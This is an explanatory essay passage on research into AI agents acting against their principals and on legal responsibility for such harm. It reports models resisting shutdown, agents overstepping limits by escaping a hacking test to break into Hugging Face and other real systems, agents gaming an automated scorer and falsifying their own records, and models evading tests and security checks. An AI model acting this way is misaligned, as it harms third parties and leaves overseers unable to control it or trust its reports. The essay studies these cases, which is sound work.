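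This is good evidence against the explanation that the model wanted to survive for its own sake, since such a model would have had the same reason to resist after the researchers clarified the order. The remaining explanations are that the model may have been confused about what its principals wanted, or that it may have resisted so it could finish the problems, like Omohundro's chess robot. Under either explanation, the model should give way once it learns that shutdown matters more than the problems. Telling the model that another agent will finish the problems could help distinguish the two explanations. If it then accepts shutdown without any clarification of the order, it had probably been resisting in order to finish the problems.

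Whatever the reason, the result is less frightening than headlines about AIs refusing to die suggest, and a developer can prevent most of it by adding one sentence that says which instruction takes priority. But managers rarely rank their instructions. An office agent told to finish the accounts by Friday, and also to stop whenever somebody asks, might resolve the conflict as o3 did.

Confusion is a weaker explanation for the blackmail, because many models used personal affairs as leverage even when the researchers had plainly told them not to.

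### Hostile answers after training on bad code

In those experiments, the conflict came from the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, describes a different problem, in which training changed the model itself. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. None of the examples discussed AI, violence or people's welfare.

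The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 per cent.

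Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it to teach a class about security. So flawed code alone doesn't make a model hostile. It apparently matters that the examples show an assistant giving an unsuspecting user something harmful.

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside the affected models that was also strong when a model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the models' answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. Their explanation, which fits the role-play view, is that narrow training makes the model more likely to play a bad character it already knew from text, rather than teaching it many new vices.

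Anthropic found in November 2025 that reward hacking could have a similar effect. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research in 12 per cent of runs. The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The wider misbehaviour seems to have depended more on what the cheating implied about the model's character than on the cheating itself.

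This research weakens one reassuring reply to Hinton, which is that an aim training instils by accident will usually be close to the intended one. A small change in training produced answers that had nothing to do with code. But GPT-4o still answered normally most of the time, which does not suggest a steady hostile aim.

### The comparison with signing apes

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticised much of the research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

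Research into ape language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace's results led funders to withdraw their money from the whole field.

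Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

The critics also complain that studies lack proper comparisons. One study tested whether models cheat at chess and counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might just have been bad moves. The critics accept that o3 cheated often in that study, trying to alter the board in 74 per cent of games. They object to using perfect behaviour as the standard, because a system that responds somewhat randomly will fall short of it even without any ill intent.

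They also think that a sinister cover story can make an ordinary result look alarming. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also said that another was better, and the model wavered between them, nobody would call this a threat to humanity. The critics consider this formally equivalent to many findings in the field, such as a model wavering between finishing its problems and shutting down. Lastly, they object to words like "pretending" for systems that can play many roles, since an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be law-abiding offstage.

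Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result confirmed that the dessert analogy fits the shutdown experiments well. The analogy is less convincing as a reason not to worry, because a model that wavers over an order to stop could do a lot of damage if the same conflict arose in real use. The criticism about comparisons does not apply to emergent misalignment, where Betley and colleagues compared models trained on flawed code with models trained on secure code and models trained on flawed code that users had requested.

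Critics of the blackmail study mainly object that Anthropic built the scenario to produce blackmail. Anthropic itself says that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The 96 per cent rate is therefore almost no evidence of how often an agent in a real office would blackmail somebody.

Anthropic's researchers had said much the same when they published the study, and they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Their claim was that a model can choose blackmail without instructions, and one clear case is enough to prove that, just as a crash test is informative even though few people drive into concrete blocks. But the study was also meant to persuade people. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant "to have something to describe to policymakers"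 and that the results were "visceral enough to land with people".

The 2026 experiments address some of the criticism. Lynch and colleagues report rates with margins of error, publish their transcripts, and, in the labelling experiment, compare conditions that differ by a single sentence. One of the researchers works at UK AISI, where the critics also work. But the team chose the scenarios because something went wrong in them, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often models choose harmful actions in ordinary work either.

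### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-designed test can be unreliable if the model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Early evidence for this awareness came from asking models whether a transcript was from a test, and Summerfield and colleagues were sceptical of it. A model might be good at sorting transcripts without applying that skill to its own situation, just as a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to detect where its own computer is.

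Newer models consider, without being prompted, whether they are being evaluated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, first saw this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1 or 2 per cent of cases. By the time of his 2025 talk, the rate had reached 20.6 per cent (Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored were weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

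The figures are hard to compare across models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning a possible alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have identified possible tests less often, or it may have identified them just as often but mentioned them less.

Anthropic tries to get around this by looking inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is Anthropic's published report of the model's test results. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, investigators found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is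 that the system card has little information on whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

That omission makes it harder to judge how safe the model is. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He also explains that Fable 5.2, the version for general use, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

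In a small experiment, a researcher who writes under the name peralice put Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line at the top of the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which had rates of 57 and 53 per cent (peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that part of Fable 5.2's improvement may be confined to obvious tests.

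UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in tests that followed a security incident in July 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. If it thinks nobody in the scenario exists, it may treat blackmail as a move in a game. Critics can therefore cite evaluation awareness against alarming results as well as reassuring ones. Claude's results suggest the opposite effect, since it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of cases when it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it said it was being tested.

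However, a model's statement that nobody is real may be an excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation for UK AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

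OpenAI compared tests with real use directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six handled them worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect. It did better if the stated purpose was correct and worse if it was wrong. This may also explain why a single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, because the line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark.

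Tests can overstate or understate how harmfully a model would behave in real use, depending on the model and on what it infers the test is about, so no single correction can turn a test score into a forecast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its safety tests and real use, but this measures the error only for behaviours it can observe in both.

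## Incidents of 2026 in which agents acted without instruction

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Unlike Anthropic's blackmail study, in which the executive was fictional, this incident harmed a real company, which had to shut the agents out of its servers.

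### What OpenAI asked its agents to do

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break into the program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Agents were told that they could use only that flaw and would fail if they used any other approach. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

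Many of the tasks were impossible because nobody could reach the flag through the specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reconstructed what followed. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

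On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a system they all used to install software. It asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this unsanctioned message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

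The agents almost immediately worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking, and they could apparently have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not using, and attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how it worked.

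On 10 July, one agent found valid Hugging Face login details on the public internet. The next day, agents used them to get much deeper into the company's systems, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

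### Why the agents joined the attack

The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive each agent expressed, so most agents have several tags.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts, in a private dataset | 89 |
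| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. These counts are rough because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the motive tags, and the two motives often overlapped.

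The table does not list harming Hugging Face. If the agents intended anything directly, it was to get information, and they broke in to get it. The agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and its own test. When other agents looked and found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which it would have had no reason to do if it had wanted to damage the company.

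OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents cheated mainly when honest work had failed. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This difference may partly reflect working time, because hard tasks keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

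Two thirds of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or login details, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is close to what Hinton and Omohundro predict. But the agents did not always try to stay in operation. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another was reluctant to give up its very large remaining budget, but agreed after other agents pressed it.

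Bostrom had allowed for such exceptions in software that can copy itself. Many of the volunteers also thought they had already spoiled their own attempts by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool for agents, and believes the models carried this habit over to the message board, but their concern for one another did not help Hugging Face.

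### What the agents knew about their limits

The agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, so their search can't establish what proportion of the agents understood the limits.

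Agents seldom stopped even when they knew the limits. The investigators describe one that refused altogether after it saw another agent's uploads to Hugging Face and judged them malicious. A different agent found that it could delete or restart machines the company was using. It did neither because of the ethical risk, but it kept exploring with stolen login details.

One agent discovered that it could send email from a system that agents had broken into, and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It worried that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, so it asked on the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had also found the Hugging Face login details and posted them for everybody to use.

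That agent evidently had some representation of what people would object to, and it could persuade another agent to act accordingly. It applied this standard to an email but not to breaking into a company's servers, so it is hard to explain the agents' conduct as simple ignorance of the rules.

The agents also had many opportunities to tell someone. A search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans to what others were doing, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task, and others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

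### Whom the agents were trying to fool

The intrusion would support Hinton's warning more strongly if the agents had conspired to deceive the researchers testing them. Hundreds of them did conspire, in the sense that they coordinated in a channel nobody had approved. They also tried to deceive, and learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, but the investigators found only small trials of this, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

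The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. Whenever the investigators saw an agent reason about changing the records, the agent said the change was meant for the scorer. The agents described the cheating openly in their chain of thought, where any human reader would have found it. OpenAI also reports little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

There were exceptions. At Hugging Face, agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions that would have misled an engineer who found them. Agents also thought often about how to get past automated security checks at both companies. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage that could expose them. The comparison conveys how much effort the agents made, but the students are hiding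 from people, while the agents were often thinking about automated checks.

The evidence does not support the idea that the agents were plotting against the researchers. It is less reassuring about what the agents would do if a person were keeping them from a passing score, because no human was checking their work as they went along. Researchers also rely on scores to find out what a model can do, so an agent that fools the scorer also misleads the researchers, whether or not it meant to.

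### How far OpenAI invited the attack

No human aimed to harm Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had told the agents to hack only an assigned program through an assigned flaw, and the agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI foreseeably invited the attack, because it had received several warnings.

In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the same software system. On 13 May, one of them searched for a file it needed using login details that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public. By 26 May, agents had found an unauthorised route to the internet, and a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this at around the same time. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity that staff traced to ExploitGym, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software system, and responders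 found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents had not yet grasped the significance of the message board.

OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour in training. It told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time from there, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

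Anyone who had put all this together by 7 July should have expected more agents to break out, but an attack by hundreds of agents at once on another company's servers was much harder to foresee. It is reasonable to class the intrusion as an autonomous harmful action that human carelessness made possible, though someone who gives more weight to the events of May could argue that OpenAI had invited it. Whether the company is legally at fault is a separate question.

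OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It later built a new test of how readily models attack systems outside their task. It reports that the rate of such attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, which suggests that the circumstances mattered a great deal. But the experiments were preliminary, and even at a hundredth of the rate, some attacks would still occur if a company ran enough agents.

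### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not run the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and added one of their seven questions, which asked whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

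The investigation also did not cover what happened after 13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the software system. They then got into part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. This activity set off the alarm that led OpenAI to discover both it and the attack on Hugging Face.

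There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

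The basic account of who attacked what is probably still reliable despite the use of Sol, because OpenAI's own report supports it. Relying on Sol casts more doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, since a model that favored the agents might describe their motives too kindly. OpenAI's researchers were separately searching for severe deception and had found nothing notable, but they had not finished.

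Some critics object to the terms of the investigation. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role* complains that OpenAI chose the dates, assembled the data, paid for the computing and had the right to redact the result. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for restricting them, and wanted AI companies to grant the sort of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand when it investigates air crashes.

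The investigators acknowledge part of this problem. They say they knew their report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. Cotra went further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

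### A false murder tip and other actions on real websites

Anthropic's models also took actions on other people's websites that nobody had asked for. Anthropic described several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

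In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the witness form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system marked Claude's false tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable"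 and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Nobody intended to mislead the police, but Anthropic gave Claude a task that could easily lead to it. A model that has to invent tasks on random pages will sometimes come across a form, and filling it in is an obvious task to invent. It's less clear whether Claude treated the page as an exercise and wrote what a witness might write, or recognised that a real detective could read the message. A tester could investigate this by repeating the task with a line on the page saying that officers follow up every tip. If Claude stopped submitting the form, it had probably failed to consider the consequences the first time. That explanation would be much less plausible if it still submitted the form.

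The cases where Claude got around a payment or an access token look more like Hinton's subgoals. The restriction blocked the task, and Claude bypassed it instead of stopping. These harms are small, but a model can cause them without misunderstanding a web page.

### Telling instruction, error and choice apart

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face logins in files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins. Hugging Face had by then reported the break-in to the FBI.

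Matching the login details showed whose agents had done it, but not why. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, with independent researchers leading or reviewing those investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal and notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents at four major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

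An inquiry has to begin with everything the agent was told. For the Hugging Face agents, that includes what other agents told them as well as OpenAI's prompt, because a quarter of the 100 agents had joined partly in response to an assignment or a division of labour. Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. If so, some agents gave orders and others followed them, but that would not make a human responsible for choosing the target. An investigator also needs the training records, in case the model is secretly loyal to somebody, like the model at the bank.

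METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, so that they can separate error from choice. Anthropic's experience over the summer shows why this is needed. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude regularly wrote that everything it saw was simulated. Anthropic at first concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

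Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed. The results differed between models.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, while insisting that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because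 the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its fault was therefore mainly a mistake about whether it had permission, though a reckless one because it almost never checked.

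An internal research model behaved best in the original transcript, where it seemed to correct an honest mistake by stopping as soon as it realised that the systems were real. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original transcript alone had made it look safer than it was.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is more forgiving, arguing that the test accidentally gave the models false information and they believed it. This explanation fits part of the evidence on the internal model but not the experiments on Mythos 5. A false premise also can't explain everything Mythos 5 did in a separate hacking test by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in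 9 of 43 runs.

An inquiry should also explain where the behaviour came from. METR proposes searching a model's training data for similar incidents and, for more certainty, retraining the model without the suspect material to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI reviewed its own training and found examples of rewarded cheating, which may help explain the behaviour, but it has not published such a retraining experiment for the research model. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with permission to interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

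Most people whose agents misbehave can't expect a formal investigation. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a public collection of case files, includes the case of an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 after its user had ordered it to change nothing. The agent then claimed, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. The false claim could have been a lie to cover up the deletion or a second mistake, and nobody has published a formal investigation that could settle which.

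## Who is answerable, and which safeguards apply

Suppose an inquiry finds that the cost-cutting agent locked the purchasing officer out on its own initiative, and she wants someone held responsible. Her manager asked only for lower costs. The developer neither trained the agent to lock people out nor expected it to. The agent has no money to compensate her, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

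### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, on the assumption that they can predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn, because their makers cannot predict, even in principle, how the machines will behave, and that it would be unfair to blame people for what they could not have predicted. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility leave nobody to answer for some harms.

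Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say they warned the army that it might choose the wrong targets, and the commander can say he did not choose this one. The commander's excuse gets stronger as the weapon becomes more autonomous. Punishing the weapon makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

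Both arguments assume that people are at fault for an act only if they could have predicted that particular act. That is not the rule in negligence law. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion, which badly burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords still found in the boy's favour because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on the lamps. Similarly, a developer may not know whose account its agent will lock, but may know from testing that the agent works around people who obstruct it.

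This reply fails when the kind of act itself is new. The law can still compensate the victim, since it sometimes makes people pay without finding them at fault. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, has to pay for the injuries it causes, however carefully he caged it. Compensation would not satisfy Sparrow, because the dead soldiers' families may want someone to blame more than money. But some deaths are no one's fault, and a company that profits from unpredictable machines has at least chosen to expose other people to them.

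### Judging the people behind the agent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose treating AI software as a risky agent acting for the people who design, deploy and use it, and holding those people to objective standards. Many legal wrongs depend on intention, and they think current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If courts applied such laws literally, companies might escape liability by handing work to software. Under objective standards, a court might presume that the people behind the software intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences, ask whether they took reasonable care, or hold them liable however careful they were.

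Ayres and Balkin give libel as one example. An American politician who sues for libel must prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction, perhaps nobody knew about the claim. The rule exists to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people, and they point out that software needs no such protection. They would treat the chatbot like a defectively designed product.

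Under this approach, the purchasing officer could ask whether her employer took reasonable care when it gave the agent access to the accounts, without having to prove that the agent wanted her out of the way. Reasonable care seems the right test for compensation, although courts have had little chance to work out what it involves with an AI agent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take machine intention more seriously. They cite experiments in which agents kept to goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. A court could treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the system a legal person.

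The two approaches would handle Qwen 3.8's false invoices differently. Fraud normally requires somebody who knows a statement is false. Under Ayres and Balkin's standards, a court would ask whether Bottleneck Labs was careless in leaving the agent alone with an email account. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the court might treat the invoices as deliberately false and attribute them to the company. That would give a victim a stronger claim, but the court would first have to decide what Qwen was aiming at, which investigators find hard even with full access to a model.

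Other scholars want to make AI agents legal persons, as companies are. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has granted personhood to non-human entities such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. In that case, making the agent a legal person would let the purchasing officer sue it, but nobody could pay her or explain what happened.

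### What the statutes cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The legislature was concerned about "both malicious uses and malfunctions", according to findings quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

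The text of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
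- evade the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both the threshold for damage and one of the kinds of conduct, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists them together as though any one were enough.

The clause on weapons mainly concerns misuse, since somebody presumably wants the weapon, and the clause on evading control mainly concerns autonomous harm. The clause on crimes covers some of each, because it depends on whether a human was supervising, not on whether a human wanted the harm. It could apply to a criminal who launches a hacking agent and leaves it unsupervised, and to an agent that picks its own victim.

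That clause also leaves intention unclear. A killing is murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind, but the statute puts an imaginary human in the model's place without specifying what that human was thinking. If the human has the model's beliefs and aims, a court has to decide what those are. If only the outward conduct counts, the same killing could be murder or an accident.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act makes the same distinctions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

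The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 separated misuse more explicitly. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if that person's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. This limit did not apply when an AI agent chose the harm itself. The final version replaces this test with California's wording.

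California's AB 316 has also applied since 1 January 2026. It created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, presented it as a guarantee of accountability in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Lawyers at Baker Botts call the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

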